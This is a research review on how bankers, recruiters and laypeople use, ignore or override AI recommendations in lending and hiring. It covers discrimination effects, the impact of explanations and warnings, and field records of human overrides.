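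HR staff earned four points for every sum that one of their chosen applicants had got right, minus a 100-point wage. Bankers earned whatever one of their chosen borrowers had sent back. All 528 applicants had already done both tasks, so the researchers also knew how the rejected ones had performed.

### Advice that made little difference

The professionals made little use of the grades. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. People followed the fair and generic models equally often, although the researchers had predicted that they would follow the fair ones more.

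The table shows the average performance of the applicants whom the professionals chose, and of those whom the models recommended.

| | Points repaid (banking) | Correct sums (HR) |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals without AI | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Professionals with the generic model | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| The generic model's recommendations | 119.8 | 64.8 |
| Professionals with the fair model | 107.2 | 59.9 |
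| The fair model's recommendations | 114.9 | 61.2 |

Professionals who decided alone did no better than if they had picked applicants at random, and those with AI earned no more than those without it. Most participants would have earned more by always following the model, according to the conference paper on the study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues).

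At the study's exchange rate, though, the differences in the table come to only about 20 to 85 cents per person. Some participants may not have thought that worth much effort. Others may have had a different goal. When the researchers asked whether it mattered more to pick the best performers or to give everyone a fair chance, the average answer was near the middle of the scale. Someone who ignored a grade for the sake of fairness lost money but didn't necessarily make a mistake.

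The researchers also had too little data to set aside a separate group for testing, so they warn that the models may be less accurate with new applicants than the reported figures suggest.

### Bias in the choices

Without AI, the professionals chose the woman about 54% of the time when given a man and a woman who were otherwise alike, although 51% of participants had said beforehand that they preferred male applicants. The preference for women came from HR staff, while bankers showed no gender preference.

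The fair model removed this imbalance. The effect of the generic model is less clear. The conference paper and the full report's summary describe a bias against women among participants as a whole, but according to the report's results chapter, the preference for women shrank overall and turned into a preference for men only among male professionals.

The generic model also made participants less likely to choose Italians. The change was larger among Italian professionals, who had shown no bias against Italians when deciding alone. German professionals had such a bias, and the fair model didn't remove it.

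The generic group followed the model very little, but it made more than 5,700 choices, enough for a slight push in one direction to show up. The same could happen at a bank. Credit officers might ignore most of the software's recommendations and still refuse one group a little more often because of it, and no officer would notice this from their own files.

The Centre concluded in the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The professionals in this experiment didn't prevent it, even though they had been warned that the generic model took gender and nationality into account. Everyone in the generic-model group got this warning, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

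On average, participants rated the generic and fair models as equally fair. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely than other participants to have followed its recommendations, so an employer who asks recruiters how much they rely on a tool may learn little.

### What the professionals said afterwards

The researchers interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment and later held workshops with seven of them. Many put their employer's interests first. One German participant who worked in finance asked whose perspective to take and added, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Some participants were willing to accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy.

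That participant understands that the bank wants to make a profit but leaves out its duty to obey discrimination law. A credit officer who thinks only profit counts has no reason to object when a model marks down Italians, provided the loans make money. Thirteen volunteers can't show how common this attitude is, but the example suggests that a reviewer can misjudge a recommendation because nobody has explained what the organisation wants when its goals conflict.

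Participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. They also wanted to know how their decisions had turned out, so they could tell whether they or the software had been right. Most thought people were better than software at judging individual circumstances and soft qualities, such as how someone comes across in an interview. They couldn't show this in the experiment, because the "interview" was only a score on a screen.

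### How little there was to know

Workshop participants questioned some of the characteristics on the screen, such as income for a hiring decision and education for a loan. One interviewee wanted to see a CV. These complaints point to the study's main weakness as evidence on domain competence, since the tasks gave participants almost no chance to use their professional knowledge.

A recruiter may know which qualifications can substitute for each other, or whether a career gap matters in a particular job, but this knowledge doesn't help predict how fast a stranger adds up numbers. A credit officer knows how to check whether an applicant's income will last and what other debts they have. In the lending game, every borrower had the money and only decided whether to give it back. Professionals who couldn't predict which borrowers would repay might still be good at judging a mortgage application.

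The researchers also had no comparison group of laypeople, so they could not tell whether bankers and HR staff used the advice any differently from people outside those professions. About 44% of the participants had more than five years' experience in their field, but neither publication reports whether these participants chose better or followed the models more than the rest.

The participants may even have been more careful than their colleagues. Roughly a third of the people who started the survey failed questions about the rules, and the researchers excluded them.

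### Better software, less attention

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, then at Harvard Business School, gave recruiters a task somewhat closer to their work. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* describes the experiment, in which 181 freelance recruiters each judged 44 applications for a software engineering job. They had to select every candidate whose mathematical ability was above a certain level, and they received their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The applications used data from an international survey of adults that had included a maths test, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers.

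One group worked without AI. The others used software that was right about 75%, 85% or nearly 100% of the time, and they knew how accurate theirs was. The 75% and 85% versions came from algorithms that engineers had written for a study published in 2020, so this is evidence about an earlier generation of tools. Participants reviewed 12 practice applications with feedback, then 32 that counted towards the results.

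The table gives the percentage of correct decisions, calculated from Dell'Acqua's estimates. The more experienced recruiters are the 72% who agreed that they had "considerable experience" in recruiting.

| Software | All recruiters | Less experienced | More experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 69.9% | 73.2% |
| Right 75% of the time | 75.4% | 70.3% | 76.3% |
| Right 85% of the time | 74.4% | 72.4% | 74.2% |
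| Nearly always right | 84.8% | 86.7% | 84.1% |

Recruiters did no better with the 85% software than with the 75% version. Dell'Acqua argues that people stop paying attention when software is good. Recruiters did spend less time on each application with the better software, about 19 seconds compared with about 30.

The evidence that worse software led to better decisions is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The one-point gap in correct decisions could easily be due to chance. The result is stronger on a second measure, which also gives credit for being confident when right, but even that difference is of borderline statistical significance.

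Inattention can't be the whole explanation either. A recruiter who paid no attention and accepted every recommendation from the 85% accurate software would have been right 85% of the time. The recruiters with that software were right only about 74% of the time, so they must have overturned more good recommendations than bad ones. Recruiters with the nearly perfect software knew it was right more than 99% of the time, yet overriding it lowered their accuracy by about 15 percentage points.

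Popular accounts can exaggerate the finding. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* as saying that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. In Dell'Acqua's figures, the recruiters with high-quality AI did about two points better than those without AI, a difference too small to rule out chance.

More experienced recruiters seem to have gained more from the weakest software and less from the best. Dell'Acqua suggests that they were more inclined to think for themselves, which helps when the software makes many mistakes and hurts when it makes almost none.

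This is plausible, but the sample is small. Only 49 of the recruiters in the analysis counted as less experienced, or about 12 for each row of the table. With the 75% software, the more experienced group gained 2.7 points more than the less experienced group. Dell'Acqua's standard errors imply a margin of about six points either way, so the true difference could be zero or could favor the less experienced group. The same is true for the nearly perfect software, where the difference is about six points and the margin about seven.

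### Trusting people but following software

In Dell'Acqua's experiment, the advice always came from software. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022), in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, compared advice from software with advice from a person. They asked 694 French professionals who take part in recruitment to choose between two CVs for a job as an HR manager. One CV matched the job description exactly, and the other was clearly weaker.

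Some participants got no advice. Others read a recommendation from the head of a recruitment agency or from an invented AI company called HR Predict. Half of the recommendations from each source favoured the stronger CV and half the weaker one. This study also predates the spread of chatbots, and the researchers wrote the supposed algorithm's recommendations themselves.

Participants rated the agency head's advice as more trustworthy than the software's, by about 0.4 points on a nine-point scale. But when the advice was wrong, the software's swayed them more. Without advice, 36% put the weaker CV first. When the software recommended that CV, 55% did. When the agency head recommended it, 40% did, an increase that could be due to chance.

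Wrong advice from the software did harm, but good advice from either source helped little. It didn't significantly widen the gap between the scores participants gave the two CVs.

Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux point out that participants may have followed the software because they assumed it had spotted something they had missed. The experiment also used only one job and one pair of CVs, so the result could depend on something particular to those documents.

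Without advice, more than a third of the professionals preferred a candidate whom the researchers had deliberately made less suitable. Four HR experts had checked the materials, and half of the participants had at least three years' experience of selecting staff.

Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux measured each participant's expertise by combining years of experience with the number of applications they usually screened. People with more expertise were more likely to choose the weaker CV when the software recommended it. The odds rose by an estimated 44% for each step on the expertise scale, but the 95% interval runs from a 1% decrease to a 107% increase, so the result falls just short of statistical significance. It is also unclear whether the analysis covered everyone who got advice from the software or only those who got wrong advice. If the effect is real, it contradicts the idea that experienced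 recruiters resist bad advice. Expertise had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the software.

### Experiments since 2025

None of these studies shows how people respond to a language model. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington came closer by simulating one. More than 500 people, recruited online in the United States, chose candidates for 16 occupations with recommendations from the simulated model. They were members of the public, so the study doesn't show how recruiters would behave.

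The qualified candidates were equally good but differed in race. People chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate when they had no AI recommendations or when the AI favoured neither group. When the AI favoured one group, people chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time.

This is far above the 55% among the bankers and HR staff, but the two tasks were too different to show that professionals are harder to mislead. Wilson's participants had little reason to prefer one qualified candidate over another, so the AI's recommendation could determine their choice. In the Joint Research Centre's study, the applicants usually differed in several ways, and the researchers had told participants that the generic model used gender and nationality.

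In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied recruiters doing their ordinary work at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. The recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, software has first offered them a list of suggested candidates, based on a comparison of the text of each CV with the text of the job advertisement. Recruiters can look through the list or skip it.

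Across nearly 59,000 vacancies, the software's lists of candidates were less balanced by gender than the lists recruiters made by themselves. Recruiters who looked at the software's suggestions and then searched for more people produced the most gender-balanced lists.

The setting may explain some of the difference from the Joint Research Centre's results. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs and gender from its recruiters, while the Centre's participants saw gender on the screen. Jobindex recruiters could also add their own candidates instead of having to choose between two.

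But this wasn't a randomised experiment, because recruiters decided for themselves when to use the suggestions, partly according to the industry and how hard the vacancy looked to fill. If they used them more often for jobs where both men and women were easy to find, the lists would look more balanced whether or not the suggestions helped. A balanced list may also contain unsuitable people. Jobindex doesn't know whom employers hired, and 71% of the people its recruiters contacted never replied.

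### Experience is not the same as knowledge

The experiments offer little support for having an employer's most senior staff do the reviewing. Without AI, Dell'Acqua's more experienced recruiters were right about three percentage points more often than the less experienced ones, a difference that could be chance in groups this small. Dell'Acqua's results conflict with those of Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux on whether experience helps people resist bad advice, and neither result is firm.

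One reason may be that recruiters never see how the people they reject would have performed, so years in the job don't reliably teach them to predict who will do well. A recruiter who started out believing that applicants with long experience do better work could still believe it 15 years later. A colleague with two years in the job who has learned that experience is a weak predictor may judge a recommendation better.

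Experience can also be irrelevant to the task. Someone who has spent a decade hiring salespeople has had little practice in judging mathematical ability. A researcher who measures experience in years would also treat two credit officers with ten years' service each as equals, even if only one of them remembers to count the bakery's existing debts when reviewing its loan application.

Experiments with professionals show that bankers and recruiters often use advice badly. None of the experiments tested what participants knew about lending or hiring, so they don't show whether more knowledgeable professionals use advice better.

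To see whether knowledge helps reviewers, researchers could test credit officers on assessing loans, then have them and a group of laypeople review old files with planted errors. If it does help, officers with high test scores should catch more of the wrong recommendations than equally experienced colleagues with lower scores, without overturning more of the right ones.

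## Experiments that give reviewers more knowledge

If well-informed credit officers review better than their colleagues, it might be because they are more careful or enjoy the work more. Researchers can rule this out by choosing at random who gets the extra knowledge. They have tried giving participants knowledge of lending, warnings about software errors, explanations of individual results and short lessons on AI. Most participants were laypeople, so the results apply more to beginners than to experienced reviewers.

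### Lending knowledge on the screen

In *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI*, Dikmen and Burns (2022) had non-experts use a simulator of peer-to-peer lending, in which individuals lend to each other through a website. An AI assistant helped them choose investments. Some participants could also consult knowledge about lending that expert decision-makers had identified.

People with this extra knowledge trusted the assistant less and relied on it less when it was wrong, but their investments did no better overall. One possible reason is that an investor who spots a bad loan may still not know which loan to choose instead. Another is that they also turned down some good advice, which could have cancelled out the benefit.

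*A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Dikmen's thesis from the same year, describes what appears to be the same experiment, with 60 participants. One group saw the lending knowledge on a separate display, another had it built into the assistant, and a third did not receive it. The thesis also found less reliance on wrong advice, but it reports better task performance. With about 20 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a large difference in performance, so it is still unclear whether the knowledge improved performance.

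The participants had information they could look up while they worked, not a course in lending, and a bank could cheaply provide the same kind of help. A note beside the income field saying that seasonal earnings need a two-year average might help a new underwriter with the fishing guide's application, but it would do little for one who already knows the rule.

People who know a subject may also be quicker to stop trusting a tool. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) had participants review an image classifier whose accuracy stayed the same while the order of its errors varied. Knowledgeable users who met errors early formed a lasting bad impression, while those who started with correct results adjusted their trust as they went along. The study measured trust, so it doesn't show who would have made better decisions.

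### A warning that the software makes mistakes

*Check the box!* (2023) tested whether a warning helps people catch errors in hiring software. The 93 participants, 90% of them students, played HR professionals. They picked five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, head of a marketing department and branch manager of a psychosocial facility. A dashboard rated the applicants, and participants could click through to more detailed pages.

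Each task contained three deliberate errors. The dashboard overrated two applicants who didn't meet an essential requirement, and underrated a third because it didn't recognise the academic title "Magister". Reviewers had to leave the overview page to find these errors.

One group got only basic instructions. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors and that participants should check all the relevant information. A third read that the GDPR made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to give their reasons afterwards.

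| | Basic instructions | Error warning | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Correct choices out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Participants' rating of their own decisions, out of five | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The warning led people to check more, and they thought they had chosen better, but their choices didn't significantly improve. If an employer asked its recruiters whether such a warning had helped, they would probably say it had.

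The article still recommends warnings to improve decisions. Its evidence is that participants who looked at more of the detailed pages tended to choose better applicants. But those participants may already have been more conscientious, and when the warning prompted one group to look at more pages, that group didn't choose better. However, every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five, which left little room for improvement, so a harder task might have shown a benefit.

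The warning that errors might occur was also vague, because it applies to every applicant's rating. A note that the dashboard doesn't recognise the title "Magister" would have led participants to one of the errors, provided they knew what level of qualification the title represents.

Participants in the third group felt more responsible, but they neither checked nor chose significantly better than those with basic instructions. The dashboard showed half of the participants a single matching percentage for each applicant and the other half separate ratings for education, abilities and personality, but both halves chose equally well.

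*Check the box!* suggests planting errors in the system and pointing them out when people miss them. In earlier simulations of industrial process control, people who had experienced errors during training relied less on the system later. A recruiter who once overlooked a "Magister" might remember that mistake better than a general warning.

### One loan and a list of reasons

Many tools explain each result by listing the facts that influenced it most. Suppose a self-employed electrician applies for a van loan at the bank that breaks even at a default probability of 11.8%. The model's average estimate is 8%, but it estimates a 14% chance that the electrician will default and recommends refusal. The screen lists how much each fact raised or lowered the estimate.

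| Fact | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Three credit applications in the past month | +4 |
| Low profit on last year's tax return | +3 |
| High credit card balance | +1 |
| Eight years in business | −2 |

A layperson can easily follow this list and will probably find it convincing, because asking three lenders for money and having a low income both sound bad.

An experienced credit officer would want to know more about the first two lines. The electrician may have made all three applications for this van while comparing lenders. Depreciation on tools bought years ago may be lowering the profit on paper without taking any cash out of the business now. If either is true, the real risk could be below 11.8%. The officer should then correct the data and run the model again, if the system allows it.

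Both readers can see what influenced the model, but only the officer knows enough about lending to ask whether it should have.

### Counting the same fact twice

*Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) found that lists like this can even make decisions worse. In its experiment, 607 laypeople decided whether to invest ten units with various borrowers. A borrower who received the money could repay the investor twenty units or keep everything. As in the Joint Research Centre's lending game, borrowers were always able to repay, so repayment depended only on their willingness.

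Participants saw ten traits of each borrower, including competitiveness, patience and agreeableness. They made ten decisions alone, then 20 with an AI's prediction of whether the borrower would repay, and then the first ten again without help. One group saw only the predictions, while the other also saw how much each trait had contributed to each prediction.

| Share of decisions that earned the most money | Predictions only | Predictions with explanations |
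|---|---|---|
| Before using the AI | 60.3% | 60.7% |
| While using it | 63.1% | 57.5% |
| Afterwards | 62.7% | 56.5% |

The damage came mainly from one trait, high competitiveness, which according to the explanations counted heavily against a borrower. The AI still predicted that some of the most competitive borrowers would repay, because their other traits made up for it. Participants who saw explanations overruled 46.5% of these favourable predictions, compared with 21.2% among those who saw only the predictions. Nearly all the predictions they overruled were right.

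The AI had already accounted for competitiveness, so these participants in effect counted it twice, like the underwriter who marks a borrower down again for irregular pay.

The participants were wary of competitive borrowers before they saw any AI, and the explanations made them warier. But they had initially given the most weight to agreeableness, which the explanations showed had almost no effect on the prediction. They relied on it less while the explanations were on the screen, then went back to relying on it as before. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits existing beliefs and discount the rest.

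Bauer and colleagues then tested 153 experts from the German property industry, who estimated the asking price per square metre of flats in Frankfurt and Cologne. Experts who saw explanations changed their views of what a feature was worth by an average of €299, compared with about €165 for those who saw only predictions. When they were initially confident in a view, they gave an explanation a weight of about 0.45 if it agreed with them and 0.15 if it didn't, where 1 means adopting it completely. For views they were less sure of, agreement made no significant difference.

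The experts also applied what they had learned to a very different housing market. The explanations had shown that flats in Frankfurt and Cologne cost more in districts with many Green voters. The researchers then asked about a flat in Chemnitz, a smaller eastern city. For a district with few Green voters, the experts who had seen explanations estimated €3,140 on average, while those who had seen only predictions estimated €5,141. The first group's estimates were no more accurate. A credit officer could make the same mistake by learning from a car-loan model that some fact matters and then applying it to mortgages.

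### Explanations of wrong results

Explanations would be most valuable if they helped people notice when the AI was wrong. *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) tested whether they do with 288 people recruited online, most of whom knew little about approving loans. Each person practised on eight loan applications with feedback, then decided eight more without it. Some had no AI, some saw only the AI's prediction with accuracy and confidence figures, and the rest also saw one of four kinds of explanation.

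Lists of influential features didn't significantly improve accuracy by the study's own standard. The most promising alternative was the counterfactual, which shows what would have to be different in an application for the AI to reach the opposite result. Counterfactuals narrowly missed the same standard, although the study's abstract reports that they improved accuracy.

In a later exploratory analysis, Cau and Spano report that counterfactuals led people to agree more with correct predictions but tended to lower accuracy on those same loans. These results can't both be true, because agreeing with a correct prediction is a correct decision. The numbers would be consistent if the benefit came from the loans the AI got wrong, which would be good news for reviewers, but testing that needs a separate experiment.

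The clearest result was that the odds of participants following a prediction were about 3.4 times as high when the AI's stated confidence was high as when it was low. Yet the researchers had chosen the eight loans so that the AI was right on two of the four high-confidence predictions and three of the four low-confidence ones.

*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations made errors more persuasive in hiring. The study asked 218 people, about 40% of whom had experience as recruiters, to rate how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants saw each applicant's CV and a score from the software. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half of the participants also saw a chart of how five facts, such as the final grade and English skills, affected each score.

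The participants noticed a problem with the low scores. Their ratings differed from the low scores by 27 points on average, and from the accurate scores by 15. But participants who saw explanations stayed closer to the low scores, while explanations made little difference when the scores were accurate.

Participants could have checked the chart against the CV on the same page. One applicant had an above-average grade and spoke fluent English, and the chart showed both counting against the applicant. People don't need recruiting experience to know that fluent English shouldn't hurt an application for an office job, so participants had the knowledge they needed but apparently didn't make the comparison. Recruiting experience made no significant difference to the main results.

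The effect was small and came from an exploratory analysis. The "accurate" scores were based on ratings by six graduate students in industrial and organisational psychology, so a participant who disagreed with those scores wasn't necessarily wrong.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how explanations can improve results without making anyone better at spotting errors. Its participants got advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. They made the correct decision 61.8% of the time when they saw only the overall advice, and 66.9% when they also saw explanations and separate advice for each type of data. The extra information led them to follow the AI more often, but they were no better at telling good advice from bad. Following the AI more often raised their score because it was usually right, and would have lowered their score if it had usually been wrong.

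Across all versions, participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. They would have done better by accepting all the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on how people use AI advice, also found mixed results, with several methods making no difference or doing harm.

A study that measures only trust can't show whether explanations improve people's decisions. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) used a simulated loan approval task and found that interactive explanations increased people's engagement and confidence. That may not be a good enough reason for a bank to buy the tool, because in Hunsicker and colleagues' experiment, people who saw explanations felt they understood the software better but corrected its errors less. Cau and Spano's participants found counterfactuals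 harder to understand than lists of features, even though counterfactuals did at least as well on accuracy.

### When experts can check the explanation

Explanations have worked better for people who could check them. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) gave domain experts heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the AI most. In one experiment, workers at an electronics factory judged 9,600 times whether a product had a defect, and a second experiment used a medical task. A factory worker can check the coloured spot for a scratch, but a credit officer who reads that three credit applications added four points has nothing similar to look at and has to find out what the applications were for.

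Experts may also benefit from learning how a tool works before they start. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts could make a prediction themselves or hand the task to an AI. Those who first received an explanation of the AI's overall logic became better at judging their own ability, and they handed over tasks more often and with better results. This happened mainly when the explanation showed that the AI's logic differed from their own.

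That is an argument for system knowledge, but it also depends on domain competence, since people can notice such a difference only if they have their own approach to compare. The task differs from a reviewer's, though, because someone who hands a prediction to the AI doesn't then have to look for mistakes in it.

The most encouraging result from lending comes from a field experiment that researchers discuss in an ASU News interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). They varied whether loan evaluators could see the main signals behind an algorithm's result. Evaluators and the algorithm together did better than either did alone. The benefit came when evaluators overrode the algorithm mainly where they had noticed contradictions in its results. Disagreeing with it too much made decisions worse.

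An evaluator might see a long record of repaid loans listed among the reasons for a refusal. To recognise the contradiction, the evaluator needs some idea of whether a fact should count for or against the applicant. The evaluators in this experiment judged loans in a real setting, which may be one reason they did better than the laypeople in the laboratory studies.

### Short lessons on AI

General AI literacy, which the EU's AI Act asks organisations to support, could also help by teaching people when to doubt any tool. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a short exercise in which people played the part of a language model being trained. Afterwards they scored 55.2 on an AI literacy scale, compared with 51.4 in a control group. The largest gain was in data literacy. Scores for AI ethics and for recognising when an AI is trying to persuade someone hardly differed.

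The study was about persuasion, so it doesn't show whether the exercise would help anyone spot a bad loan recommendation. None of these experiments compared AI literacy training directly with training in lending or hiring.

There is only an indirect comparison between AI literacy and domain knowledge. The error warning in *Check the box!* was a very short lesson in AI literacy, and it increased checking without improving choices. The lending knowledge in Dikmen and Burns's experiment reduced reliance on wrong advice and may have improved investments. These results slightly favour domain knowledge, at least for beginners, but the two experiments were small and used different tasks and measures.

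A bank could make the comparison with its own trainees by giving one group an hour of training on how AI systems fail and another an hour on how to assess self-employed income. Both groups would then review the same files, some with planted errors, and the bank would count the errors each group caught and its false alarms. Each group would need to judge about 350 wrong recommendations for the bank to reliably tell a catch rate of 70% from one of 60%. That means 18 trainees per group with 20 errors each, or more in practice, because some trainees will be consistently better than others.

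The choice of errors could decide the result. If most concerned self-employed income, the second group would have an unfair advantage. If most were obvious glitches, such as a score calculated from an empty field, the hour on AI might be enough.

The best use of an hour also depends on what the reviewer already knows. A trainee may not realise that the electrician's depreciation takes no cash out of the business. An officer who has assessed small firms for 15 years knows this and might gain more from learning which facts the software has already taken into account.

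## Records of real overrides in lending and hiring

Some banks and employers record whether staff followed or overrode a recommendation, and what happened afterwards. These records cover real loans and jobs, and staff could often get information that wasn't on their screens. But no errors were planted in the recommendations for staff to find, so researchers have to judge from the outcomes whether the overrides were wise.

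### Managers who hired against a job test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired for the same low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their skills, personality and likely behaviour at work. An algorithm then rated 48% of applicants green, 32% yellow and 20% red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whoever they preferred.

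The main outcome was how long each person stayed. The median worker left after 99 days, and the firms paid for several weeks of training, so early departures were expensive. The test helped predict them. Among workers who had left, those rated green had stayed 12 days longer on average than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red. After a workplace adopted the test, its new hires stayed about 25% longer.

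The researchers counted an exception each time a manager hired someone ahead of an applicant with a better colour. Suppose five greens and five yellows apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. The yellow was hired ahead of four greens, so there are four exceptions. Hiring two yellows would have made ten exceptions, the maximum, so this manager's exception rate is 40%. Dividing by the maximum allows comparisons between managers who had different applicant pools. The average rate was 22%.

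A manager might make an exception because a yellow applicant said in the interview that they had done similar work for years, or because the two supported the same football team. The records don't show which. Hoffman and colleagues reasoned that well-informed managers and biased or mistaken ones will both make many exceptions, but with different results. If exceptions come mainly from good information, managers who make more of them should hire people who stay longer. If their hires leave sooner, bias or error must play a part.

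One study of 445 managers compared those at the same workplace who had similar applicants. Managers who made exceptions to hiring recommendations more often hired people who left sooner. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, or about ten percentage points, the people hired stayed for about 6% less time.

A second test compared applicants whom a manager passed over one month, but the firm hired later, with the applicants hired ahead of them. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. Compared with reds hired ahead of them, passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer and passed-over yellows about 12% longer.

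The data don't include job offers, which is their main gap. If every green turns down an offer and the manager then hires a yellow, the records show exceptions that the manager didn't choose to make. The result held when the researchers looked only at groups with at least as many greens as jobs, where it is less likely that every green turned down an offer.

The finding is also an average, so some managers may have known things that justified their exceptions. Hoffman and colleagues warn that limiting exceptions could hurt those managers. They also expect managers' judgment to be more useful in hiring for complex jobs than for this one, where people worked alone on a single task.

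### What tenure leaves out

Tenure and performance can favour different candidates, as in the salesperson example, so a manager may have been hiring for something other than tenure.

The researchers checked this using output per hour, such as calls handled, for 62,427 workers at six of the firms. Managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people. The estimate was slightly negative, and the data rule out all but a very small gain.

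That answers only part of the objection. The output figures cover only about a quarter of hires, all of whom stayed long enough to finish their training. They also don't show whether a call-centre worker was polite to customers or willing to work nights. A manager who hired a yellow-rated applicant because the green-rated ones couldn't start until the following month may have met the firm's most urgent need.

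Output per hour was about the same for greens, yellows and reds. In this job, the test predicted who would stay much better than it predicted who would produce more, so a manager who read "green" as "better worker" would have misunderstood it.

### Recruiters who chose from a list

Kaya and Bogers measured gender balance among the candidates recruiters contacted at Jobindex, a Danish job portal. They divided the share of women in the CV database whom recruiters contacted by the share of men, so 1 means parity. The ratio was 0.81 when recruiters searched without looking at the software's suggestions and 0.85 when they looked at them first. If Jobindex had contacted the software's top suggestions, the ratio would have been 0.70.

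Recruiters chose when to look at the suggestions, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may come from the kind of vacancy. Comparing figures from the same vacancies avoids this problem. In the 37,070 vacancies where recruiters looked at the list, the top suggestions had a ratio of 0.71, while the candidates whom recruiters contacted from the list had a ratio of 0.79. The recruiters therefore selected a more balanced group than the top suggestions.

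Kaya and Bogers suggest that the software may have learned its imbalance from choices recruiters made before Jobindex hid candidates' names and photographs from them. If so, later recruiters were partly undoing those choices, probably without knowing it.

The ratio counts every CV online, regardless of occupation, so a month with many vacancies for electricians would lower it even if recruiters treated every female electrician fairly.

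### A slider for suppliers

Lending records usually contain a clearer outcome. For *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) ran an experiment with 428 companies that sell to other businesses on credit. The companies subscribed to a service that used a neural network to predict whether each customer would pay on time and then recommended a credit limit. Costello sat on the service's advisory board.

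At the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the companies got an on-screen slider to raise or lower the recommended limit. The instructions were to use it if they had private information about a customer. The other half could still depart from the recommendation, but less easily, because many needed the service's report to get a loan approved internally.

Companies with the slider departed further from the recommendations. They made many small cuts and fewer but larger increases, and did not lend more in total. Over the next two months, late payments fell by 13% more at these companies than at the others.

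The improvement came almost entirely from private firms with no social media accounts. The slider made no clear difference for listed companies or private firms on social media. This is probably because the model already had plenty of data on those customers, while the supplier knew things about the obscure ones that weren't in any database. For example, one supplier had noted a customer's promise that "we will eventually pay you guys", made in gratitude for generous terms.

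When many suppliers were competing for a customer, lenders with the slider had more late payments than those without it, but their total orders rose 68% more. They may have knowingly accepted slower payers to win business. A credit manager who looked only at late payments would count those decisions as mistakes, while a sales manager might not.

Two months is a short time to judge credit decisions. The service also didn't save the slider's positions, so the researchers had to infer its use from how much each company lent. They couldn't see refusals either.

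### Loan officers who spoke to the borrower

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Its AI model uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, for how long and at what interest rate. A loan officer then talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024.

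The officers earned the company an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan on the AI's terms. But they reduced the profit on about 43% of the loans, so reviewers need to know when the officers helped.

When loan officers' notes contained information from the conversation with the client, their loans earned more relative to the AI's terms, by roughly 0.2% to 0.5% of the amount lent. One officer wrote that a client had a court case pending "but he is the plaintiff". A lawsuit usually suggests that a borrower is in trouble, but this borrower was the one suing. Other notes recorded that relatives would support the business or explained an odd movement of cash.

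Loan officers did worse with borrowers from their own home town and when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. These and similar pressures cost about 0.6% to 1% of the amount lent. Officers also did worse at busy times of day.

The same was true when the borrower had loans from other lenders, or when the officer asked for figures that the AI had already processed. Chen and colleagues attribute this to algorithm aversion, and one officer told them that ten years' experience gave better judgment than the model. But a borrower with several loans may just be harder for a person to assess.

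Chen and colleagues found that loan officers added less value when they had handled few loans from the borrower's industry. This is the closest result to a finding about domain competence. The analysis allowed for lasting differences between officers, so the result isn't just due to weaker officers having less experience. An officer who has assessed 50 restaurants may judge the next one well but have little to add to the AI's recommendation on a textile workshop.

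The profit figures are much less informative about whether officers can spot a bad borrower. The AI had recommended refusing about 61% of the approved loans. For these, the researchers assumed the company would have lent the money to someone else at the average interest rate, but still based repayment on what the actual borrower did. A borrower who didn't repay would therefore have counted against the AI too, even though it had advised against the loan.

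The officers lent about 27% more than the AI recommended, which tends to raise profits when nearly everyone repays, as these borrowers did. The company also pursued late payers by contacting their relatives and business partners, so a profitable loan wasn't necessarily one the borrower could afford.

### Thin files and complicated files

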